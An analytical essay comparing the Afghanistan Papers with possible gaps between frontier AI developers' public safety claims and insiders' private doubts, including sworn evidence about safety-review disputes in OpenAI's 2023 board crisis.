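# Public claims of AI safety progress and insiders' private doubts

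## Safety claims, private doubts and how a gap between them can be shown

An institution can report progress that its own people do not believe in. For years, American officials told the public that they were making progress in the war in Afghanistan. In US government interviews that most of the speakers expected to stay private, insiders described a failing war, as Whitlock reported in *At War with the Truth* (2019). The Washington Post obtained the interviews, known as the Afghanistan Papers, and published them in 2019.

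The companies that build the most capable AI systems also report progress, including on safety, and some of their own people have had doubts. Whether this is the same pattern is an open question. The comparison is a way of sorting the evidence and does not settle whether anyone lied. No published work appears to have made it for AI companies.

### The companies and what they claim

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Outsiders depend on these companies for much of what they know about the dangers, because the companies run many of the tests and keep the results. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published by a group of current and former employees in June 2024, says that the companies have substantial non-public information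 about the adequacy of their protective measures, and that not all of them can be trusted to share it voluntarily.

Even outside evaluators rely mostly on public material. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that one safety index bases its grades largely on published policies, research, press reports and the companies' own disclosures. Four of the nine companies did not respond to a survey from the institute behind the index. An index of this kind can expose a thin policy but can't show whether the staff believe in it.

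A safety claim here means a developer's public assurance about one of four matters. Developers make these claims in blog posts, interviews, testimony and system cards, which are the reports they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The examples below are invented.

- A risk is low: "Our new model gives a would-be bioterrorist no meaningful help."
- A safeguard works: "Our filter stops people from using the model to plan a cyberattack."
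- A promise is kept: "We ran every test that our safety framework requires before release." (A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.)
- Research is advancing: "Our work on alignment, which means making models pursue the aims we intend, is ahead of schedule."

Claims about keeping promises are easier to check than claims about research progress. If a promise required a test, the test either took place or did not, so a claim that the promise was kept can be plainly false. Whether research is "ahead of schedule" depends on whose schedule is used and on a forecast about problems that nobody has solved yet.

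California law covers the four kinds of claim unevenly. The state's 2025 act on frontier AI (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12) bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own safety frameworks. These rules cover the first three, at least where the danger is catastrophic. The act has no clause about research progress, so a company that exaggerates its alignment work probably runs little legal risk unless the claim also bears on how it manages catastrophic risk.

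A private doubt is an insider's belief, unpublished at the time, that a safety claim is false or overstated. This definition is deliberately narrow, so an engineer who thinks advanced AI may end in disaster but agrees with every sentence in the company's latest system card has a serious worry but no private doubt in this sense.

### Four conditions

To show a gap between what a company claimed and what its people believed, the evidence has to supply four things:

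1. a public statement with a date;
2. an insider's belief from the same period, also with a date;
3. a single proposition that both of them are about;
4. evidence that whoever made the public statement knew of the doubt.

The dates matter because honest people change their minds. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Comparing his old figure with a reassuring remark made after the change would make him look two-faced, though he had only revised his estimate. Doubts recalled years later are also weaker evidence. If an insider says in 2026 that she had doubts in 2023, events since then may have coloured her memory, a problem that also affects many of the Afghan interviews.

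Accusations tend to be weak at showing that the public claim and the private doubt are about the same proposition. On the day the 2024 letter came out, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the employees called their company reckless but offered few details. The letter identifies no particular false statement. "The company is reckless" and "this model passed its tests" can both be true, and a person can believe both. A general alarm may deserve more attention than a dispute over one sentence in a system card, but it isn't evidence that the sentence was false.

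Showing deceit also requires showing that the people who made the public claims knew about the private doubts. In a company with thousands of employees, the executive who signs a statement may never have heard from the engineer who disbelieves it, especially if reports grow more optimistic as they move up. Failing to pass on bad news is a serious organisational fault, but it is different from deceit. The accusation against the Afghan war's leaders was stronger, and it rested mostly on what they knew. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders wrote in *What we learned from the Afghanistan documents* that policymakers were aware that success was unlikely while they stressed progress in public.

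However, a speaker can know of a doubt without agreeing with it. A head of safety, for example, can read an engineer's objection carefully and conclude that the engineer is mistaken. A case can therefore meet all four conditions, and so establish a gap, without settling whether the speaker was honest.

### Four explanations, one pair of quotations

After the Afghanistan Papers appeared, Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, summed up the picture of senior leaders in them as "either systematically deluded or intentionally misleading others". Two options are too few for the AI cases. At least four explanations can account for a gap:

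- lying, where the speaker believes the claim to be false;
- selective reporting, where the speaker publishes true favourable facts and leaves out true unfavourable ones;
- sincere optimism, where the speaker has some of the bad news and believes the claim anyway;
- ordinary disagreement, where staff who share the same facts judge them differently, and the public statement follows one camp.

An invented case shows how hard it is to tell them apart. On 1 March, an engineer at a company writes to a colleague, "The bio filter isn't ready. I got past it twice this week." Two days later, the company's head of safety writes in a system card, "In testing, our filter blocked 99% of requests for help with biological weapons." The two quotations would look damning side by side in a newspaper.

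Public claims about AI safety may be lies. For example, a head of safety would be lying if the last full test gave 91%, she had the result in her inbox, and she published 99% because the launch depended on it.

Or suppose the 99% is accurate but comes from a test in which people asked the model once and gave up. In a second test, people kept rephrasing the request for an hour. It went badly, and she left it out. Everything in the system card would be true, but readers would still come away believing that the filter stops a determined person, which she knew to be doubtful. She and the engineer disagree about that claim.

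In another version, she had heard about the engineer's two successes and asked for a fix. The fix went in on 2 March, and she believed it had closed the hole. She may have been wrong, and too quick to believe it, but she wrote what she thought.

The gap could also come from an ordinary disagreement. Suppose the engineer, who got past the biological weapons filter twice in three thousand attempts, thinks such a filter should never fail. Nine colleagues have seen the same logs and think that rate is about as good as filters get. The head of safety agrees with the nine, but a reporter happened to hear from the engineer.

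The two quotations alone don't show which of these histories happened. A reader could tell them apart using the surrounding documents: the result of the last test, the list of all the tests, the record of the repair and the opinions of the other nine. For the same reason, a single alarming message, however vivid, is weak evidence by itself.

Optimism about AI safety can be sincere. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had quit his job in AI safety because he expects current strategies to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He probably means it, since he gave up his job over it. Other researchers think he is badly wrong, as the article's title suggests. An executive who speaks confidently about alignment could therefore be reporting a view that some independent researchers share, and doubts among colleagues would not show that the executive is insincere.

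California's law bans "misleading" statements as well as false ones, so a true but slanted account can break it. It exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A California Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Several of the statements at issue in the AI cases predate the law, but its test of good faith and reasonableness is still useful for judging them.

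### What different kinds of evidence are worth

Evidence of private doubt about AI safety comes mainly from resignation letters, leaks, sworn statements and surveys. Each type of evidence meets some of the four conditions well and others poorly.

A resignation letter is signed and dated, and its author has given up a job, which is a fair sign of sincerity. But people who resign on principle choose what to write about, and they tend to choose the largest issue that troubles them. A researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 warned that AI companies are "gambling with our lives", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). That is a judgement on the industry, and it contradicts a particular safety claim only if the researcher also names one. A non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a current or former employee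 to criticise the company, may also keep out the details that would let others check the criticism.

Leaks vary in strength more than any other kind of evidence. An internal memo with a date, an author and a list of recipients can come close to meeting all four conditions, while a remark from an unnamed source may meet none. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. It draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, but some of them work outside the two companies. The insiders also disagree. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Anthropic's spokesperson did not dispute their concerns with an optimistic claim, saying instead that "the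 hardest safety work is still ahead". The article is therefore good evidence that employees are alarmed, but much weaker evidence that their private views differ from their companies' public claims.

Anonymity alone is a poor reason to dismiss a leak. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, counted sixteen cases in twelve months in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists, and compared them with six earlier whistleblowers who eventually gave their names. It judged the anonymous disclosures to be, if anything, more specific about operations. Insiders also have reason to stay anonymous, since one of the six named whistleblowers won legal vindication but cannot find work.

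Accounts of private doubts lose value with each retelling because details drop out. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a US government-commissioned report whose co-author said that the level of concern among AI workers was "difficult to overstate". A reader learns from this how strongly the co-author felt about the interviews, but not who doubted which claim or when.

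Sworn testimony is stronger evidence because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and because the other side's lawyers can question the witness about documents. It can also draw answers from people who would never have volunteered them. But it often comes years after the events, witnesses answer only what the lawyers ask, and many have a stake in the result. It is most useful when it explains a message written at the time.

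Investigators can also compel disclosure of such messages. On 29 September 2026, California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state's frontier AI law should give investigators more records to examine. A developer that blacks out part of a required safety document must keep the full text for five years, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while giving public bodies the power to check it.

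Of these kinds of evidence, only surveys can estimate how common a doubt is, but they are bad at tying it to a particular claim. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a survey by a private firm, Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The headline presents this as silence about safety, but the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy", so an unknown share of the silence may have concerned a product that gave wrong answers. Nearly one in four also said their company overstated what its AI can do, but an employee who thinks the product is weaker than advertised might, if anything, find it less dangerous. "AI workers" is also a wide category, and only some of them work for frontier developers.

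AIWI has designed a survey that avoids part of this problem. It is open only to employees of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and AIWI uses controlled recruitment to check that respondents work there. AIWI has also promised not to compare or rank the companies. This removes one motive for respondents to slant their answers, but it also means that readers cannot use the published results to test what any one company said.

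Every survey of this kind can overstate or understate doubt, depending on who answers and how openly. Worried people may be more likely to respond, which inflates the doubt. Others hold back even when a reviewer asks them directly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives some of the reasons: employees may share in the rewards when a model ships or the company's value rises, and those with confidentiality agreements may fear breaching them. The paper recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews, which would help, though anonymity makes it harder to establish who knew what.

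The best single piece of evidence would be a dated internal message about the public claim, sent to the person who made it, with the reply attached. Such messages seldom surface, so most of the AI cases rest on a mix of weaker evidence. Each case ends with a short verdict on which of the four conditions the evidence meets.

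## What the Afghanistan Papers revealed

The Afghanistan Papers are mostly notes of interviews that a US government watchdog held with people who had planned the war, fought in it or advised on it. Congress created the watchdog, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), in 2008 to investigate waste and fraud. In 2014 its head, John Sopko, began an $11 million project called Lessons Learned to work out what had gone wrong. His staff interviewed more than 600 people over the next four years, most of them Americans.

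The Washington Post sought the interviews after a 2016 tip that Michael Flynn had given one, according to Just Security's *Afghanistan Papers, the Miniseries*. Flynn, a retired general who had run military intelligence in Afghanistan, was then supporting Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Post requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and SIGAR refused. The newspaper sued in 2017 for the Flynn interview and in 2018 for hundreds of others, as its reporter Craig Whitlock recalled in the Hillman Foundation's *Craig Whitlock wins January Sidney for 'The Afghanistan Papers'*. SIGAR eventually released more than 2,000 pages covering 428 interviews, with 366 of the names blacked out, and the Post published them on 9 December 2019.

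The records vary in quality. About 30 are word-for-word transcripts, and the rest are typed summaries. John Allen, who commanded the war from 2011 to 2013, gets five paragraphs, while Ryan Crocker, the US ambassador for part of that time, gets 95 pages. *The Washington Post's "Afghanistan Papers" and U.S. Policy* (Thomas, 2020), a briefing for Congress, notes that at least four of the named interviewees disputed the views SIGAR attributed to them.

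Whitlock compared the interviews to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that leaked in 1971. The Pentagon Papers were stronger evidence because they drew on cables, memos and intelligence reports, whereas some of SIGAR's interviews took place up to 15 years after the events. The Post did have one set of records from the time, the short memos that Donald Rumsfeld dictated as defence secretary, which he and his staff called "snowflakes".

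### Public assurances and later testimony

Both halves of each pair below come from The Washington Post's first instalment. Each insider was describing a period that includes the public statement.

| Public statement | What an insider later told SIGAR | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2008. Jeffrey Schloesser, a US division commander in Afghanistan: "Are we losing this war? Absolutely no way." | 20 February 2015. Douglas Lute, who coordinated Afghan war policy at the White House from 2007 to 2013: "We were devoid of a fundamental understanding of Afghanistan." | Over six years |
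| March 2011. David Petraeus, commander of US and NATO forces, to Congress: "important but hard-fought progress" | 16 September 2016. An unnamed senior National Security Council official: "The metrics were always manipulated for the duration of the war." | Five and a half years |
| 4 September 2013. Mark Milley, a US general in Kabul, on the Afghan army and police: "very, very effective in combat" | 3 August 2016. Bob Crowley, who advised US commanders in 2013 and 2014: "Every data point was altered to present the best picture possible." | Almost three years |

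Schloesser and Lute contradict each other less than the layout suggests. Schloesser was talking about whether the US was losing, and Lute about whether it understood the country. An army can win battles in a country it doesn't understand, so both remarks could be true. Lute also said "we", which makes his remark closer to a confession than an accusation. A better reason to doubt Schloesser is that he and other commanders were urgently asking for reinforcements when he spoke, though he may have believed the reinforcements would be enough.

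Petraeus and the unnamed official were both discussing the extra troops whom President Obama sent between 2009 and 2011. The official said the White House and the Pentagon constantly pressed for figures showing that this "surge" was working. Officials tried counting troops trained, violent incidents and territory held, but none of these measures gave an accurate picture. The official's account doesn't establish what Petraeus himself had seen or believed.

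Crowley made the most direct allegation of distortion, but he didn't say that Milley had altered any data or knew that someone else had. Other witnesses' accounts are more relevant to what Milley claimed. American trainers told SIGAR that the Afghan forces were incompetent, unmotivated and full of deserters, and one officer guessed that a third of police recruits were "drug addicts or Taliban". None of the trainers expressed confidence that the Afghans could ever hold off the Taliban alone. Their testimony doesn't necessarily contradict Milley, since troops can fight hard every day with American support and still collapse without it.

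The series' best-documented gap between public claims and private assessments barely depends on the interviews. In June 2006 Barry McCaffrey, a retired general back from a fact-finding trip, reported that the Taliban had made a strong comeback and predicted "very unpleasant surprises" within two years. In August Marin Strmecki, a civilian adviser, warned Rumsfeld in a classified 40-page report that the Taliban were growing stronger and that Afghans were turning against their corrupt government. In October Rumsfeld's speechwriters produced "Afghanistan: Five Years Later", a paper listing more than 50 encouraging facts, including the training of over 19,000 women in "improved poultry management" and a 300% rise in average speeds on most roads. Rumsfeld called it "an excellent piece" and wanted a lot of people to see it. His staff sent a version to reporters and posted it on Pentagon websites.

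Here the doubts and the public statement are dated a few months apart, and the warnings went to the man who approved the statement. The public claims and private doubts are less closely linked, because facts about poultry or roads don't contradict a warning about the Taliban. This looks like large-scale selective reporting. David Richards, the British general who took command of NATO forces that year, later told SIGAR about a tense meeting with Rumsfeld. Rumsfeld asked him why things were getting worse in the south, Richards blamed a shortage of troops, and Rumsfeld said he disagreed and told him to move on. If Richards remembered this correctly, Rumsfeld accepted that the south was deteriorating and disputed only the cause.

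### From a unit's rating to a press briefing

Several interviewees described separate stages in the reporting of an Afghan army unit's rating. Together, their accounts give a plausible route from an outpost to a public statement, though no interviewee followed a single report all the way.

The process starts when an American officer arrives for a one-year tour. The director of SIGAR's Lessons Learned programme described this stage in SIGAR's *Oral History Project Interview 12*, which was recorded in 2023 and so is not part of the Afghanistan Papers. The officer's assigned unit is rated by colour in several categories, such as logistics and command-and-control, and every rating is red. The officer has orders to turn the ratings yellow by the middle of the year and green before leaving. Officers did turn them green, which the director attributed to human nature.

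The colours then went onto charts, which an expensive machine printed on very large sheets, John Garofano, a strategist who advised US Marines in Helmand province in 2011, told SIGAR. He said the charts might carry a caveat that the figures weren't scientific, but nobody was willing to discuss what the numbers meant, or how the number of schools built, for example, brought the mission closer to its goal. The Lessons Learned director similarly complained that aid programmes usually measured what they delivered, such as books, rifles and buildings, and seldom whether it had worked. Even accurate figures for deliveries could therefore show almost nothing about progress.

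At headquarters in Kabul, Crowley found that people were more willing to hear about small problems than large ones. Officers could report that armoured vehicles were running over children, because a new directive could fix that. They were not welcome to raise doubts about whether the Afghan government was willing, able or honest enough to do its part. This is worse than a general preference for good news, because reporting that includes enough small problems looks candid.

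At higher levels, staff merged reports from many places. Flynn told SIGAR that this "watered down" the intelligence, and that commanders and policymakers each added their own twist. The National Security Council official recalled that in Washington, even figures that were still bad were interpreted hopefully. A rise in attacks was explained by the larger number of American targets, and if attacks were still rising three months later, that was taken as a sign that the Taliban were getting desperate.

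A general who told reporters that the war was making progress could have been repeating a summary that he had no part in distorting. Upward bias makes reports more favourable as they pass from the people who do the work to the people who speak for the institution. It can produce a false public statement without anyone telling an outright lie, although Crowley's testimony suggests that some people along the way did more than word their reports favourably.

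Incoming officers often found that their predecessors had overstated progress. According to Flynn, every commander left saying that he had accomplished his mission, and Whitlock quotes him adding that the next one would find the area in a terrible state. The Lessons Learned director saw the same pattern in the ratings, which rose during each tour until a newcomer looked at the green boxes and said they weren't green at all. After a year, SIGAR's auditors revisited some of the top-rated units, labelled "independent", and found that they weren't independent. The military later renamed the top category "independent with advisors". When SIGAR asked whether this meant that the units couldn't cope alone, someone at the Defense Department said no, they were independent but had advisers with them.

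Inflated scores explain only part of this. Once a unit reached the top rating, the Americans moved its advisers to a weaker unit, and the director said that units then got worse. Some of the green ratings may have been accurate while the units still had American help, but they were a poor basis for telling the public that Afghan forces would soon manage alone.

Sopko blamed the pressure that each rotation faced to show results. In January 2020 he told Congress that the system had created a disincentive to tell the truth and had almost required people to lie, according to Army Times' *There is a disincentive to tell the truth about progress in Afghanistan* (2020).

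### What SIGAR's own reports left out

SIGAR had issued seven reports drawing on the interviews by the time The Washington Post published them. Whitlock found that the reports omitted the harshest criticisms and the names of more than 90% of the people interviewed. In its second instalment, the Post said that SIGAR had sanitised the interviews to avoid controversy and dropped a planned report on failings in the war strategy.

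In *Setting the record straight on 'The Afghanistan Papers'*, Sopko (2019) called the accusation of sanitising absurd. He said that the law required his agency, SIGAR, to protect confidential sources, and that hundreds of news stories showed it was willing to anger generals and ambassadors. SIGAR had given the Post the Flynn interview in December 2017 and the Lute interview in March 2018. He asked why the newspaper had not published them then if they mattered so much.

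He has a good case on the names, since hiding a source's identity protects the source and need not soften the message. The reports also described failure openly. According to one from May 2018, gains in the districts where the coalition had tried to restore order rarely lasted after its troops and civilians left. For The Week's *The Afghanistan Papers were always hiding in plain sight*, the journalist Ryan Cooper read 56 emails summarising SIGAR's work and found almost nothing positive. An email from October 2016 compared the Afghan army's official strength of 319,595 with an Afghan official's estimate of about 120,000.

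But Cooper also agreed with Whitlock that SIGAR had left out the harshest remarks, especially those about deceiving the public. Readers of the published reports could therefore learn that the programmes were failing, but not that some insiders thought officials had misrepresented the failure.

SIGAR's staff have described pressures that could soften a report without anyone ordering it. An analyst in SIGAR's *Oral History Project Interview 14* said that the State Department, the aid agency USAID and the Defense Department typically reviewed drafts, and that this involved long and often political discussion of what a report should be. The US embassy in Kabul repeatedly told SIGAR's Lessons Learned programme that elections were too sensitive to study, but changed its position in about 2018. The programme's director said he was frustrated that reports had to offer recommendations for a mission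 that was still running, so they could not simply advise ending it. Readers might reasonably have inferred from those recommendations that the mission could be fixed.

### Did officials lie?

Whitlock's article opens by accusing senior officials of making rosy statements "they knew to be false". Several people with long experience of the war rejected that accusation, including some whom SIGAR had interviewed.

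*There Was No "Secret War on the Truth" in Afghanistan* (Schroden, 2019), an essay for the website War on the Rocks, is the most detailed objection. Jonathan Schroden had helped assess the war since 2007, and had both given interviews to SIGAR and conducted them for it. He argued that there was no secret, because the interviews were unclassified and SIGAR had used them in public reports. He is largely right, and Sopko also denied that the papers were a "secret" history. Just Security points out that Flynn had publicly attacked the military's intelligence work in January 2010, years before the Post sought his views.

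This objection makes it hard to call the failures secret, but a general's inaccurate assurance remains inaccurate even if an auditor has contradicted it elsewhere. The papers also made public who held these views and how bluntly they put them. In World Politics Review's *I Helped Write the Afghanistan Papers*, one of SIGAR's lead analysts wrote that anyone who had served a tour knew about the failures, but that few of the officials in charge would openly admit how improvised the strategy was.

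Schroden also noted that the interviewees were mostly looking back, often years after leaving their posts. Showing deliberate deceit would require policy memos and records of official discussions from the time, and the Post had only Rumsfeld's memos, which cover less than a third of the war. This seriously weakens the accusation. Lute's remark is good evidence of what he thought in 2015 but weaker evidence of what he thought in office. Hindsight is less of a problem for Crowley's account because he was describing what people did, though he could still have misremembered or exaggerated it. Hindsight doesn't affect the 2006 warnings to Rumsfeld or the commanders' 2008 requests for reinforcements, because both were made at the time.

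It is also unclear how many insiders alleged deception. Schroden counted 17 interviewees in the article that makes the charge, which he put at 3% of the Post's documents. The full collection had 611 documents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Confidential documents reveal U.S. officials failed to tell truth about war*, and 17 is 4% of the 428 interviews. He was right that the Post never showed how widespread the allegation was, but his count can't show that it was rare, since a news article quotes only some of the people who make a point. Thomas found that some interviewees had praised the gains since 2001, one of them claiming that Afghanistan's human development had improved more than any other country's between 2002 and 2012. The Post's stories generally left such views out.

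An article in Just Security, written by another SIGAR interviewee, objected to how the Post set quotations against each other. In one passage, Allen says that the Afghan Local Police stood their ground 80% of the time. The Post counters with an analyst who called the force corrupt and dysfunctional, although a corrupt force can still hold its ground.

Schroden's own explanation is that officials worked in a can-do culture, graded their own work, and had such unclear goals that any change felt like progress. The interviews partly support this. Dan McNeill, who took command of NATO forces in 2007, told SIGAR that before he went out he had tried to get someone to define winning, and nobody could. Schroden's explanation probably accounts for much of the optimism, but it explains altered data less well, since an officer who changes a figure knows what it was before.

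Pentagon leaders denied that anyone had set out to deceive. Milley, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that he and many others had given honest assessments based on the facts they had. The Washington Times (2019) reported that he also called the idea of a "coordinated lie" more than a bit of a stretch. He may well be right about coordination, but reports can gradually become more optimistic without it.

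An essay from the US Institute of Peace disputed the claim that officials had hidden proof that the war was unwinnable. Its author, who ran the institute's Afghanistan programme in 2014 and knew almost everyone cited in the papers, thought the real problem was that so many officials believed for so long that they could win. The author admitted having also hoped that each revised policy would work. If this is right, it refutes the strongest version of the charge, that leaders knew the war was lost and said otherwise.

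But an official who expects to win can still hide this year's bad figures to keep the public patient. Even according to the essay, the government presented the rosiest picture once it had chosen a policy. The essay concludes that institutional incentives often encouraged officials to lie to themselves. Sopko also saw incentives at work, but thought they had led officials to lie to Congress. Both explanations could be true, of different people or of the same person in different years.

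Max Boot, a military historian who had advised Petraeus in 2010, was more interested in why the war went on. He argued in *Did the Government Mislead the Public About the War in Afghanistan?* that the presidents were sceptical of what the military could achieve but judged withdrawal riskier than staying. He supported this with a National Security Council staffer's remark that the job was "to not lose". The fuller quotation in Thomas's briefing shows the staffer complaining that the Iraq war had taken Afghanistan's resources, so the remark is weaker support than it appears. The broader argument is still plausible, and it means that the length of the war is poor evidence of deceit, because a president could have known all the bad news and stayed anyway.

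Boot thought that commanders who gave optimistic briefings had mostly deceived others because they were deceived themselves. They wanted to keep up their troops' morale and protect their careers, since nobody won promotion by admitting failure. He also doubted that the public had believed them, citing a 2013 poll in which only 26% of Americans thought the military was giving an accurate picture. The public's doubt limits the harm but doesn't affect whether the briefings were accurate. Boot fully accepted one complaint, that no president had candidly told the public that the aim had shrunk from beating the Taliban to keeping them in check. After that change, reports of "progress" meant something different, and most listeners had no way of knowing it.

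### What to look for elsewhere

Anyone looking for the same pattern in another institution could start by checking who reported to whom. In Afghanistan, the officers who rated progress were also judged by those ratings. Figures from outside the chain of command are harder to manipulate. James Dobbins, a former US diplomat, told a Senate panel in 2009 that the key benchmark was how many Afghans were being killed, and that if the number was rising, the US was losing. The United Nations counted 3,804 civilian deaths in 2018, the most in any year since it began keeping track a decade earlier.

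It also matters which of the people making optimistic statements knew of the doubts. Boot noted that policymakers could get gloomier assessments from the intelligence agencies than from the military. A distribution list for those assessments would show who had received both versions.

The interviews became public because of a tip, a disclosure law and a newspaper that spent three years on the case. The SIGAR analyst in the oral history said interviewees were told that SIGAR could protect their identities but not their words. Classified records are much harder to obtain. Sopko told TIME that the war might have ended earlier if more of SIGAR's findings on the Afghan forces had been public. Most of the policy memos and intelligence reports that could show who knew what were still classified when Schroden wrote, and he expected historians who eventually read them to reach a different conclusion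 from the Post's.

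## OpenAI's 2023 board dispute and the sworn evidence

A freedom-of-information request opened SIGAR's files. Private companies aren't subject to such requests, but a lawsuit can obtain evidence from them. In 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded a rival, xAI, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. His lawyers questioned former executives and directors under oath, including about November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back within days. The suit was about money and control of a charity, so the evidence on safety came out in fragments.

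### The firing and the review

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 it announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's ability to do its job. The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) gave no example and mentioned no safety lapse. Four directors had made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

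More than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner. Sutskever changed sides, and on 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman later testified that he had made his return conditional on the old board leaving and on having a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

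WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not the report itself. The firm concluded that the November 2023 announcement accurately gave the directors' reasons, and that they had acted within their powers but hastily and without a full inquiry. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust" (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024).

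### What the directors heard about safety checks

Toner disagreed about how large a part safety played in the dispute. On a podcast in 2024, she said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. She wasn't under oath, but she was describing what she had been told as a director, so her account is first-hand.

In March 2025, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published more detail in an excerpt from a book based on insiders' accounts. Much of it concerned a safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review models before release. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the then-unreleased GPT-4. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt.

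If the insiders are right, this is the clearest false statement in the dispute, because the safety board either approved an enhancement or did not. But it may not have been a lie. Altman might have heard that three requests were going through and carelessly reported them as approved. Determining whether he lied would require the safety board's records, his exact words and some evidence of what he had seen before he spoke.

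In the second episode, a test of GPT-4 went ahead in India before the safety board had approved it, and Hagey reported that nobody told the directors. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial about the early release. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) describes the Indian release as one of the red flags that led to the firing. Both views make sense, because a model that skips its review can be harmless and still show the directors that a check they rely on can fail without their knowing.

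### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The third episode has the best evidence, because someone who took part in the conversation described it under oath. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its top lawyer, and testified that his account did not match Altman's (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

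Murati sent Sutskever screenshots about this, and he included them in a 52-page memo to the three independent directors in 2023. The section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (deployment safety board). OpenAI's lawyer went through the section with him in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he had checked little of it. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position, but he said he had thought he did at the time.

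By the trial in spring 2026, the allegation had grown again. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer replied that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that Molo's account was accurate, and Murati's testimony contradicts the claim that there was no safety review.

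The accusation became harsher as it moved away from Murati, whereas reports on the Afghan army became more favourable as they moved away from the officers who wrote them. Murati's own version is the one to rely on, and it is still serious. In it, Altman, the head of the company, misreported legal advice about a safety check to the executive in charge of safety. Kwon might have said something qualified that Altman heard as permission. That is a little less likely because Murati also described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

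The allegations about safety checks differ in who heard the statement and in how well the person making the allegation could know.

| Allegation | Who received the false or missing information | Who makes the allegation | Sworn? | First-hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman gave inaccurate accounts of safety processes | The directors | Toner, on a 2024 podcast | No | Yes |
| Altman said the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved one | The directors | Insiders, through Hagey | No | Unclear |
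| GPT-4 went out in India before the safety board's review | The directors | Campbell, on the early release; insiders, through Hagey, on the directors' ignorance of it | Campbell only | Unclear |
| Altman said lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review | Murati | Murati | Yes | Yes |
| The same | Murati | Sutskever, in his memo and deposition | The deposition only | No, he relied on Murati |

### How far to trust the witnesses

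The directors' sworn evidence was broader than any of these episodes. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the firing but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", as Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley said in her deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being informed. Shivon Zilis, a former director called as a witness by Musk's side, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about not being told of the release beforehand. Not telling directors about a product launch is poor governance, but it doesn't amount to making a false statement about safety.

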